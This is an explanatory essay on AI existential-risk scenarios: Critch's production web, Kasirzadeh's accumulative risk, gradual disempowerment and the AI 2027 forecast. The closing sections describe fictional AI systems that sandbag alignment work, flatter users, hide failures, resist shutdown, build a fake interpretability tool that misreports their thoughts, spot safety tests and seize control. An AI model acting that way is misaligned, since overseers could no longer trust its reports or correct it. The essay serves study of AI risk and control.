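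The production web is in the category of failures for which nobody is primarily responsible. The real example given for this category is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People reversed the damage afterwards. The crash shows that automated systems can together cause a sudden failure that none of them planned, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to recover.

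In the new version of the story, the companies have a mixture of goals, including profit, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. This helps answer Christiano's question about where the companies' goals come from, but it also supports his view that the systems are misaligned, since shareholders don't want growth at the cost of their lives.

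The ending is also less certain than in the 2021 version. People have to decide when and how to physically shut down the companies. At best, they succeed and face decades of hardship and possibly famine. At worst, they fight a war against the companies or die before they can organise a defence. This version has a more obvious break than the original, at least if it ends in war.

Critch and Russell say the story passes a turning point that its characters can hardly perceive. They compare human dependence on AI to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else. They recommend that some institution monitor how algorithms interact across the world and check whether people can still shut down or redirect them. Such checks could reveal that people were approaching the point of no return.

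### Critch's estimates

During the 2021 discussion, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race between cultures to give up control and safety would cause human extinction this century. He estimated at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI power, and said both estimates had fallen significantly over the previous three years.

By October 2024 he was far more pessimistic. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, put the chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI at 85%:

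- **Early loss of control (35%):** people lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, and this leads to extinction. Critch put 28 of the 35 percentage points before 2030.
- **Industrial dehumanization (50%):** people survive the arrival of AGI but gradually give up control of the economy to it, and die from pollution, resource depletion or war. He put 40 of the 50 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050.

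In the comments on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch explained that the two figures don't overlap. If an early loss of control leads to an economy without humans, he counts the extinction under the 35%.

Critch's explanation for the slow route had also changed. He now expected AI to become obedient enough to do any human job on request, and he blamed people who would accept humanity being replaced. Some might care only about their own goals, while others might dislike humanity or see AI systems as its children. This changes the answer to Christiano's question, because a company could serve its shareholders faithfully and still help cause extinction if those shareholders didn't mind the result.

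Critch expected 1% to 10% of people to go along with this, and thought that 1% to 10% of AI developers already would. He based the figure for developers on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which are a serious reason for concern but not a representative survey. One reader pointed out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power, but thought it would be harder to get them to agree that extinction was coming and to agree on what to do about it.

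Critch, who had co-founded a healthcare company, wanted to protect industries that serve people and that machines don't need, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful businesses would have a reason to keep humans alive. Another reader doubted this would work, because machines could expand so quickly that any industry serving humans would become tiny by comparison.

In November 2024, Critch's overall estimate was still 85%, and he considered the slow route more likely, according to the Doom Debates podcast episode *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024).

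Christiano also became more worried about the near future. In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff.

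He now thought that once AI fully automated AI research, algorithms might improve more in six months than in the previous decade. He also feared that training AI agents to get as much reward as possible would lead them to undermine human control and seek power. His explanation still begins with misaligned systems, as it did in his argument with Critch, but such rapid progress would leave much less time for humans to gradually lose control of the economy.

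## Kasirzadeh's hypothesis of accumulated damage and a triggering event

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how AI could weaken society through many smaller harms until a shock causes it to collapse. The collapse could leave nobody in charge, whereas Christiano's and Critch's slow scenarios end with AI systems or automated companies holding power that people can't take back.

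### Two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh counts a catastrophe as existential if humanity dies out or its potential declines beyond recovery. She contrasts two ways in which AI could cause one:

- **The decisive hypothesis:** the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by artificial superintelligence.
- **The accumulative hypothesis:** less severe disruptions build up over a long time and together erode society's resilience, "until some stressor event triggers unrecoverable collapse".

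Kasirzadeh's example of a decisive risk is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that wants as many paper clips as possible. The superintelligence kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms it could turn into paper clips.

Researchers usually call the smaller harms in the accumulative hypothesis, such as misinformation, unfair automated decisions and loss of privacy, ethical or social risks. Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to treat these separately from existential risks, because they could grow into existential risks. Many people do treat them separately. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2023 that his worries about human survival were different from the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru, which he didn't consider existentially serious.

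Grey and Segerie use Kasirzadeh's terms differently. They call a rapid collapse "decisive" if a system crosses a threshold, even when the weakness built up beforehand, whereas Kasirzadeh would call that collapse "accumulative".

### From local harm to collapse

Kasirzadeh draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. She follows a disturbance through four steps: perturbation, propagation, cascade and transition.

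| Step | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | One superintelligence pursues a dangerous goal | Many AI systems cause local and fairly minor harm |
| Propagation | It can reach all critical infrastructure | Harm spreads along particular links between sectors |
| Cascade | Its actions keep reinforcing its own goal | Sectors react to one another in ways that worsen the harm |
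| Transition | It abruptly overwhelms humanity | A shock tips a weakened society into collapse |

Suppose a fake video of a bank's chief executive frightens customers into withdrawing their money, and customers of similar banks do the same. The banks sell assets to raise cash, which lowers asset prices and weakens other banks. If this happens often enough, people may stop trusting banks altogether, and the economy settles into a much poorer state.

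### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario called "perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040 (2035 in an early draft). MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By then, people can hardly tell fake videos from real ones, and propagandists tailor their messages to each person. Criminals break into smart fridges and mirrors to steal identities, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many stop saying what they think. Companies sell AI-designed investments that look safe but aren't, and trading algorithms make markets more volatile.

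Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too suspicious of one another to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

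In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people would notice many of the harms but might not see how they add up. This differs from the erosion in Christiano's stories, where people get richer and favorable reports hide the danger.

The trigger is a weak point in the scenario. Simultaneous attacks on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the earlier damage. A smaller trigger, such as a blackout in one country, would illustrate the hypothesis better.

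### How slow decline can produce a jump

Kasirzadeh mentions catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes can cause sudden jumps, but doesn't apply it. A simple equation can illustrate the idea:

dx/dt = *r* + *x* − *x*³

Here *x* is how well society functions, and dx/dt is how fast *x* changes. *r* stands for the conditions that support society, such as public trust and spare capacity. Suppose AI harms slowly lower *r*.

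When *r* is 0, society can settle in a healthy state at *x* = 1 or a collapsed state at *x* = −1, with the tipping line between them at *x* = 0. Society recovers from a shock that pushes *x* down to 0.2 but collapses after one that pushes it down to −0.2.

As *r* falls, the healthy state gets slightly worse and the tipping line moves up towards it:

| *r* | Healthy state | Tipping line | Fall in *x* needed to reach the tipping line |
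|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Below −0.385 | None | None | No shock needed |

By the fourth row, society functions 37% less well than at the start, but the largest shock it can survive has shrunk by 89%, so someone who watched only *x* would badly underestimate the danger.

The healthy state and the tipping line meet at *x* = 0.58, when *r* reaches −√(4/27), or about −0.385. If *r* falls any further, *x* drops to about −1.15 without any shock. *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021) gives the same limits, ±√(4/27), for the range in which both states exist.

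Repairing the damage is much harder than preventing it. Raising *r* back to −0.3, or even to 0, leaves society in the collapsed state. Recovery requires either raising *r* above +0.385, which makes conditions better than they were at the start, or a large push from outside, such as foreign aid, that lifts *x* back over the tipping line.

Links between sectors can spread a collapse. *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (2019) models several linked systems with equations like this one, so that when one tips, conditions change for the others. For example, suppose a power grid failure lowers *r* for the banks by 0.2. Banks that started at 0 fall to −0.2 and stay healthy, while banks that AI-driven fraud had already weakened to −0.25 fall to −0.45 and collapse.

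Scientists use such equations as minimal models of ecosystems and ice sheets. Nobody has shown that a whole society behaves this way, and the equation has two stable states only because its author chose a cubic function. The equation shows that a slow decline can end in a sudden jump, but it is not evidence that a society's decline would end that way.

### A break that needs no hunger for power

In Christiano's 2019 account, the sudden loss of control comes when AI systems gain more by defecting than by cooperating. Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't require AI systems with goals of their own. Every system could do exactly what its user asked, if some of the users were criminals or hostile governments.

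Developers could test every model for hidden goals, find none, and still not make society any safer from this kind of collapse. Limits on AI progress might not prevent it either. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025) that even if AI stopped getting more capable, the risk could still grow as institutions used more of it.

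People could instead make society better at absorbing harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities developers create or how those capabilities spread. For example, a hospital that keeps paper records and a backup generator can continue treating patients during a cyberattack.

Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI for decisive risks, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants separate bodies to monitor each sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for problems that could spread between banks. But she leaves open how these bodies would recognise a dangerous threshold.

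They might get little warning from accidents. Vredenburgh's example is the banking system before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had been holding less and less cash for decades, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its troubles didn't lead to stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until it was close to failing. Central banks now rely more on stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks researchers need to develop similar tests for AI's effects on society.

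She also explains why caution might never seem necessary. Suppose a government rejects any project with a serious enough risk of catastrophe. One more automated benefits office adds almost no risk and does some good, so the government approves it. It could approve 10,000 such projects one at a time for the same reason, even though it would have rejected them as a single package.

### Would the collapse be permanent?

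Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can disrupt the whole world.

That explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would last. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that an unrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. The best argument for Kasirzadeh's view is probably that a worldwide collapse would leave no healthy countries to help others rebuild.

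Kasirzadeh's scenario has no power-seeking systems, which makes it easier to believe because she doesn't have to explain where they would come from. But in Christiano's account those systems also stop people from rebuilding, so her scenario needs something else to do that, such as an engineered pandemic or a war that destroyed almost everything. This makes it harder to believe. She also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that humanity could survive, and this version is much easier to defend.

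### Do the harms really compound?

The harms Kasirzadeh lists are plausible, and some already happen. It is less clear that they make one another worse. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, support research into the question but do not assume the answer. They imagine someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic reply might be reasonable, but together the replies could make it harder for the person to consider other explanations.

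Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate. Evidence from social media is mixed even for a single kind of harm. In one study they describe, some teenagers felt better when they used social media, some felt worse and others felt much the same. Li and colleagues also point out that a later reply can correct an earlier mistake. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires much more, because several kinds of harm have to reinforce one another across whole societies.

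She also discusses the objection that such a process is too complex to predict. She replies that complexity makes her model more realistic than the paper-clip story, and that it should encourage people to monitor how harms combine. Her reply gives a good reason to collect data, but it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely to be true. She suggests testing the hypothesis with computer simulations but doesn't run any.

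Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario more directly. He argues that all the feedback in it makes the risks worse, and that society in the scenario slides towards disaster with little opposition. He expects people to resist, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Fear of advanced AI could lead people to restrict it before it arrives. Countries have different laws and institutions, so Jedlička doubts that they would all follow the same path.

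This is a serious gap in the scenario, where riots appear only after the blackouts and only make things worse. But Kasirzadeh does write of a threshold beyond which correction can no longer contain the damage, which implies that it can before then. Resistance doesn't guarantee safety. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and that conflict over AI could turn violent. If it did, it might become the triggering shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

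### Whether shocks make societies stronger

Small crises might protect people from large ones. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, studied 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years, roughly estimating population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. Populations with more frequent downturns tended to suffer smaller losses and recover faster. If AI accidents have a similar effect, they could make a final collapse less likely.

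The comparison is limited partly because half of the downturns lasted 98 years or more, so people often had generations to adapt, whereas AI could change society within a few years. Jedlička warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of learning only from those who survived. This bias could affect these results too, since a population that disappeared in its first downturn could not have a second.

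Coping well with small shocks can also create a larger weakness. Riris and colleagues mention the Norse settlers of Greenland, who came to depend on food from the sea. This protected them when crops failed, but made them more vulnerable as the North Atlantic cooled.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, offer better evidence for Kasirzadeh's mechanism. They studied eight centuries of yearly records of construction and climate in what is now the southwestern United States. The societies there went through five major transformations, and the researchers found signs of declining resilience before four of them. Afterwards, people adopted new beliefs, social practices and styles of building, so these were not the unrecoverable collapses that Kasirzadeh has in mind.

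## Gradual disempowerment as loss of influence without a betrayal

In most of the accounts so far, the erosion ends in a break. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence without one, which they contrast with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers usually discuss. Their argument doesn't require any AI system to deceive anyone or coordinate with other systems. Society doesn't have to collapse either, as it does in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, and the economy could keep growing throughout.

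The six authors published the paper in January 2025 and presented a version in July at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, as that version is titled, is a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting experiments.

### The six claims

1. Large systems such as the economy and the state serve people's preferences fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
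2. Two things keep these systems in line: people's deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and the systems' need for human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces human work and thought, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
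6. If they all drift together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

A footnote limits the first claim to the view that existing systems serve people to some degree and could get worse, not that they are just or fully satisfy anyone. Some readers doubt even this limited claim. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that most citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. But if voting achieves so little, something else must explain why rich countries still provide schools for nearly everyone, and the second claim offers an explanation.

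### Explicit and implicit alignment

People align a system explicitly when they vote for a government or stop buying from a company. A system is also implicitly aligned with people when it depends on them. A state that can't function without healthy and educated workers has a reason to look after them, whatever its leaders think of them.

While people do most of the work, a ruler who cares only about tax revenue would fund schools and clinics without any pressure from voters if spending 10 on them raised later revenue by 15. Once AI does most of the work, the same spending might raise revenue by only 1. The ruler would then lose 9 by funding them, so citizens would get them only if they could force the ruler to provide them.

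Countries that depend on oil or mineral revenue, which the paper uses as an example, are a partial precedent. Their governments need citizens' taxes less, and many are undemocratic. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil. Strong institutions can apparently outlast a government's need for taxes, although Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials.

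### How the economy, culture and the state could drift

People influence the economy as workers and customers. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut companies that don't, as in Critch's production web. Earlier machines also took people's jobs, but people moved to work that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI that could do the new jobs too. People would then have no wages to spend, and companies would earn more by serving whoever had money, including other automated companies.

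Until now, beliefs and customs could spread only through people, so a cult that persuaded its members to starve themselves would soon die out. AI systems can write, recommend and discuss ideas without human help, so a harmful idea could keep spreading after the people who believed it had died.

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A president who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but has no such worry with drones. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to suggest new laws, write them and explain what the existing ones mean.

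### Why a fix in one system strains another

In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complained that when people suggest a fix, it always seems to rely on some other part of society. Kulveit compared this to a shell game, the con trick in which the pea is never under the cup that the player picks. If people lose their wages, the suggested fix is for the state to tax AI companies and share out the money. If the state neglects its citizens, democratic values are supposed to restrain it. If AI-made culture weakens those values, perhaps people can pay for better culture, which brings the problem back to their income.

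The fixes also make people depend more on their remaining sources of income. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), his critique of the paper, Tom Davidson asked why living on investments would make people more dependent on the state, since property already depends on it completely. A defender of the paper answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

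Davidson suggested that a government could give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. After that, nobody's income would depend on a yearly decision to redistribute wealth. The government would still have to stop anyone from taking people's investments.

Kulveit's point is a good reply to anyone who considers only one system at a time. It doesn't show that the fixes will fail, because the connections between systems can also help people. Citizens who own shares can pay for political campaigns, and a government that depends on their votes can protect their shares. The paper doesn't measure which effect would be stronger.

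### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people have much less influence than AI systems but may live better than ever. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need.

Suppose the economy grows to 100 times its present size while people's share of it shrinks:

| People's share of the larger economy | Their total income compared with today |
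|---|---|
| 50% | 50 times as much |
| 10% | 10 times as much |
| 1% | The same |
| 0.1% | One tenth |

People could lose 90% of the economy and still be ten times richer, so their incomes would be a poor warning sign. If automated companies compete with people for land, water and electricity, food might become unaffordable even for people whose incomes have risen. "Gradual Disempowerment" considers extinction plausible because people need a substantial amount of the world's resources to live well.

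Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post by Kulveit and colleagues, asked whether a peaceful loss of power might be a good thing. Aristocrats lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and few people think that was bad. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats relative disempowerment as a disaster in itself. But the analogy is weaker for AI, because aristocrats lost power to other humans, who needed the same food and air, and AI systems don't need either.

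### Would owners keep control?

Davidson found the economic argument unconvincing. People would lose their wages, but some would still own companies, data centres and land. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to those owners. If AI systems earned wages, people could make so many copies of them that competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

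He also didn't see why competition would force people to give up their property. An owner could let AI systems run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. He expected extreme inequality, with a few owners and officials in charge, but that wouldn't disempower everyone.

Kulveit replied that the official owner of something can have little real power over it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how it is spent. Kulveit also argued that culture shapes what owners want. His example was that people in India and Pakistan with very little money run anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate in the US and, he thought, even Elon Musk's views. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture.

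Another commenter pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time, so they couldn't live off the growth of AI. Davidson thought this supported his view, because the restriction would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest.

Richard Ngo, who had questioned Christiano's account years earlier, gives a broader reason to doubt that owners are safe, although he wasn't writing about gradual disempowerment. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), he argues that economists tend to ask what is efficient on the margin, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. American companies saved money by moving production abroad, but now most US military supply chains depend on China. A shareholder whose AI systems run everything could be in a similar position. She might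 receive dividends for years, but her power depends on what she could do if they stopped.

Ngo admits that people who think like economists have made some very good predictions about AI, including the huge investment in it. He suggests that economics may work better in the short term, while institutions are stable. That fits this debate quite well, because Davidson's argument is strong as long as courts and governments enforce ownership, and the paper is about what might happen to those institutions.

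### Where a break could still enter

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Wiblin in an interview that kings had once owned everything and held absolute power, yet ended up as figureheads. English aristocrats owned all the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

Kulveit also used kings to illustrate a gradual loss of power, but a reader objected that they hadn't lost it quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, opponents overthrew James II, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the others. The reader thought the closest equivalent would be for AI systems to seize some countries violently, after which other countries would surrender to their own AI systems without a fight.

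Kulveit also wrote that the risk of a rapid loss of control was real and unacceptably high, and that gradual disempowerment was most relevant if that didn't happen first. He said gradual disempowerment made coups more likely, and a reader asked whether he meant coups by people or by AI systems.

The paper's argument about the state suggests how either a person or an AI system could seize power. A general who attempts a coup today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems have replaced them, he needs only the systems, and an AI system trying to seize power might not need any human help. Years of peaceful automation could make a coup possible even if nobody intended that.

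In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first", even if developers successfully align AI to its users.

*Gradual Disempowerment* said Christiano had argued that sudden disempowerment was unlikely, but a reader pointed out that his *What failure looks like* includes a sudden loss of control. Christiano had argued that a takeover by one powerful system that catches its makers by surprise was unlikely.

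### Would honest advisers be enough?

Carl Shulman had argued against Critch that honest AI advisers would warn world leaders before a catastrophe, and critics of gradual disempowerment make much the same argument. One critic argued that shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their power, so they would ask AI whether a proposed change would make them lose control, and reject it if it would. Each of them could do this without any agreement with the others. Davidson found it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would end up powerless if they had truthful AI to warn them.

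Kulveit doubted that the adviser would work for the person asking, because powerful companies and governments are likely to build the most advanced AI, and weaker AI will already have changed how those institutions work. He imagined an adviser that agrees the government needs massive reform, says it can't legally help with that, and offers mental health advice instead.

People can also ignore good advice. One reader noted that Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have told him not to introduce them.

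Another defender of the paper described two competing teams of humans and AI systems. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks its AI for the same thing, provided its humans stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, Team A wins and its humans are no longer in charge.

A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive. The answer depends partly on how much human control costs. If Team B falls behind by a fixed percentage each week, its size compared with Team A's would be:

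| How far Team B falls behind each week | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 77% |
| 1% | 59% | 7% |
| 5% | 7% | Almost nothing |

These rates are invented, and nobody in the exchange offered real ones. Defenders of the paper expect the cost to be high because AI systems will be able to simulate a human meeting in seconds, so waiting hours for the real one would be ruinous. Critics reply that people can let AI systems make the decisions and still keep the profits, which could make the cost very small.

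Davidson also tried to argue the other side. He imagined that companies might stop offering truthful AI because customers preferred flattery, and because honest systems made the companies look bad. Governments might also want AI that justified their competition with rivals. He found this more convincing than he had expected. But employees would have strong reasons to want the truth, and AI that had to be honest about things people could check might well also be honest about things they couldn't.

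### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

Davidson's main conclusion was that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve either misaligned AI systems or a few people ending up with most of the power, so they aren't a separate risk. He guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved were about a tenth as likely as either of those.

Kulveit thought the scenario could happen with aligned AI if "aligned" means that a system does roughly what its developer wants. He agreed that it couldn't happen if alignment means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought.

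He expected institutions to align their AI systems to the institution rather than to the people nominally in charge. For example, a government's AI could serve the state, in which case officials would merely approve its decisions. It could instead serve the president personally, but that would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which both citizens and the state would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice the problem and change the system's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't follow the state's official aim of protecting its people.

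In the version that Davidson found most distinctive, AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. He pictured around 20 leading AI companies in several parts of the world and hundreds of other firms adapting those companies' models. To compete, people have to use systems that spend more than 99% of their effort on worthless goals of their own. Users gradually come to believe that this is acceptable, or that AI deserves to replace humanity.

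He doubted that such a halfway state would last. Companies could assign the alignment problem to millions of AI researchers thinking more than 100 times as fast as humans. Systems aligned enough to help would make their successors better aligned, while systems that sabotaged the work would pose the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. The halfway state could still persist if alignment became harder as AI grew more capable, or if companies didn't care to fix the problem.

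Davidson argues persuasively against the claim that every human would lose influence. The paper needs a stronger explanation of how well-informed leaders would lose control of systems that obeyed them. His critique does much less to undermine the claim that most people could lose their influence, which he largely accepts. He agrees that markets and competition could concentrate power without anyone deliberately seizing it.

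Some readers of Kulveit's post wanted detailed stories like those of Critch and Russell, so they could see where the argument might fail. One expected faster progress in AI and more concentrated power. Another disliked the word "gradual" because it suggests decades, when the process might take from a few months to several years.

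## Scenario forecasts of a betrayal after a period of trust

Unlike *Gradual Disempowerment*, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story with dates and ends in a betrayal. In its "race" ending, AI systems help run government, industry and defence extremely well, then kill almost everyone in mid-2030, about two and a half years after people lost their last real chance to stop them.

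The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In August 2021 he wrote a scenario that correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. For the new one, he and his co-authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and later added a "slowdown" ending to show how people might stay in control.

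### From pleasing people to working against them

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. By September 2027, with a model called Agent-4, they improve about 50 times faster, so a year of progress takes a week. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, has stolen an earlier model and is two months behind.

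OpenBrain trains its models to follow written principles. But the training mostly rewards success on hard tasks, and OpenBrain can check honesty only in narrow areas, such as well-defined machine-learning problems. Agent-3, the model before Agent-4, learns to do what looks good to OpenBrain. It flatters users and covers up failures, but it isn't plotting anything.

Agent-3 therefore resembles the systems in Christiano's 2021 story, while Agent-4 is closer to the influence-seeking systems in *What failure looks like*. After much more training on long tasks, Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, and it recognizes that OpenBrain wants something else.

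OpenBrain then finds evidence against Agent-4, but not proof. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using its intelligence to do them badly. Tools that measure Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. Each finding could be harmless on its own, but together they worry the safety researchers, who write a memo.

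In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Government officials join OpenBrain's leaders on an oversight committee, and the researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem.

The scenario's explanation of why nobody corrects the AI systems is fairly believable. People see the danger in time to act, but they can't prove it, and they think acting would hand the lead to China.

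### What people hand over

Agent-4's main task is to design its successor, Agent-5. It gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027.

| Date | What AI systems take on | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Much of OpenBrain's daily work, and its cybersecurity | Shut Agent-4 down |
| November 2027 | More freedom in product development, lobbying and defence research | Shut Agent-5 down, although it designed much of the system that monitors it |
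| December 2027 | Advising cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress | Probably still pull the plug |
| 2028 | OpenBrain's computers, government services, weapons and new industrial zones | Approve what the systems recommend |
| 2029 | A joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces the American and Chinese systems | Keep up the appearance of working, or live on a generous income |
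| Mid-2030 | Everything | Nothing |

Agent-5 gains some of this trust by fraud. It makes sure the committee never sees evidence that would make them stop. It also builds a fake tool for reading an AI system's thoughts. *AI 2027* explains in a footnote that the tool gives the right answer in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

But much of the trust comes from real benefits. New medicines arrive every week, tax revenue soars, and the government looks after people who lose their jobs so well that they are happy to be replaced. Before releasing Agent-5 to the public, OpenBrain shows that the model would always refuse malicious requests from criminals and other bad actors, but this doesn't show that Agent-5 is loyal. AI safety researchers are mocked because the disasters they predicted haven't happened.

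Kokotajlo and colleagues think their story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and they don't assume that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. A lobbyist's skill seems enough in November 2027, when the committee already wants to keep racing, but it is harder to believe it would be enough in 2028, when AI systems persuade both the American and Chinese armed forces to take people out of military decisions.

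### When permission stops mattering

People in the story never formally give up control. In mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always agree. In 2030 Consensus-1 asks to build factories on land where people live and gets permission, though by then nobody could enforce a refusal.

"AI 2027" describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 could perhaps already have carried out a coup, but people still had more physical power, including nuclear weapons. They lose that advantage over the next year. Agent-5 tells the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and the Chinese systems say the same about America. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories, and by the end of 2028 these zones produce a million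 robots a month.

The erosion therefore lasts only about three months, from Agent-4's arrival to the point of no return, although people then enjoy more than two years of peace and prosperity. In early 2030 the robot economy runs out of space. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, until they become too much of an obstacle. It then uses biological weapons to kill nearly everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors.

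### Why a hidden defector would wait

In late 2029 people know that the AI systems could easily overpower them, and every week without a betrayal makes them more confident that the systems are loyal. The more likely a disloyal system would have been to expose itself by then, the more confident they should be.

Suppose people begin by thinking there is a 20% chance that a system is disloyal. A loyal system never does anything suspicious, and a disloyal one has a chance *s* of exposing itself each month. After 24 months without an incident, the chance that the system is disloyal is:

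0.2 × (1 − *s*)^24 / (0.2 × (1 − *s*)^24 + 0.8)

| Monthly chance that a disloyal system exposes itself | Chance that the system is disloyal after two clean years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 19.6% |

Two years of good behaviour make it much less likely that an AI is a clumsy traitor, but hardly any less likely that it is a careful one. This evidence becomes weaker as AIs get better at judging when it is safe to misbehave. Tests help only if the AI can't recognise them. In AI 2027, OpenBrain gives Agent-4 fake opportunities to misbehave, but Agent-4 can tell that they are tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work.

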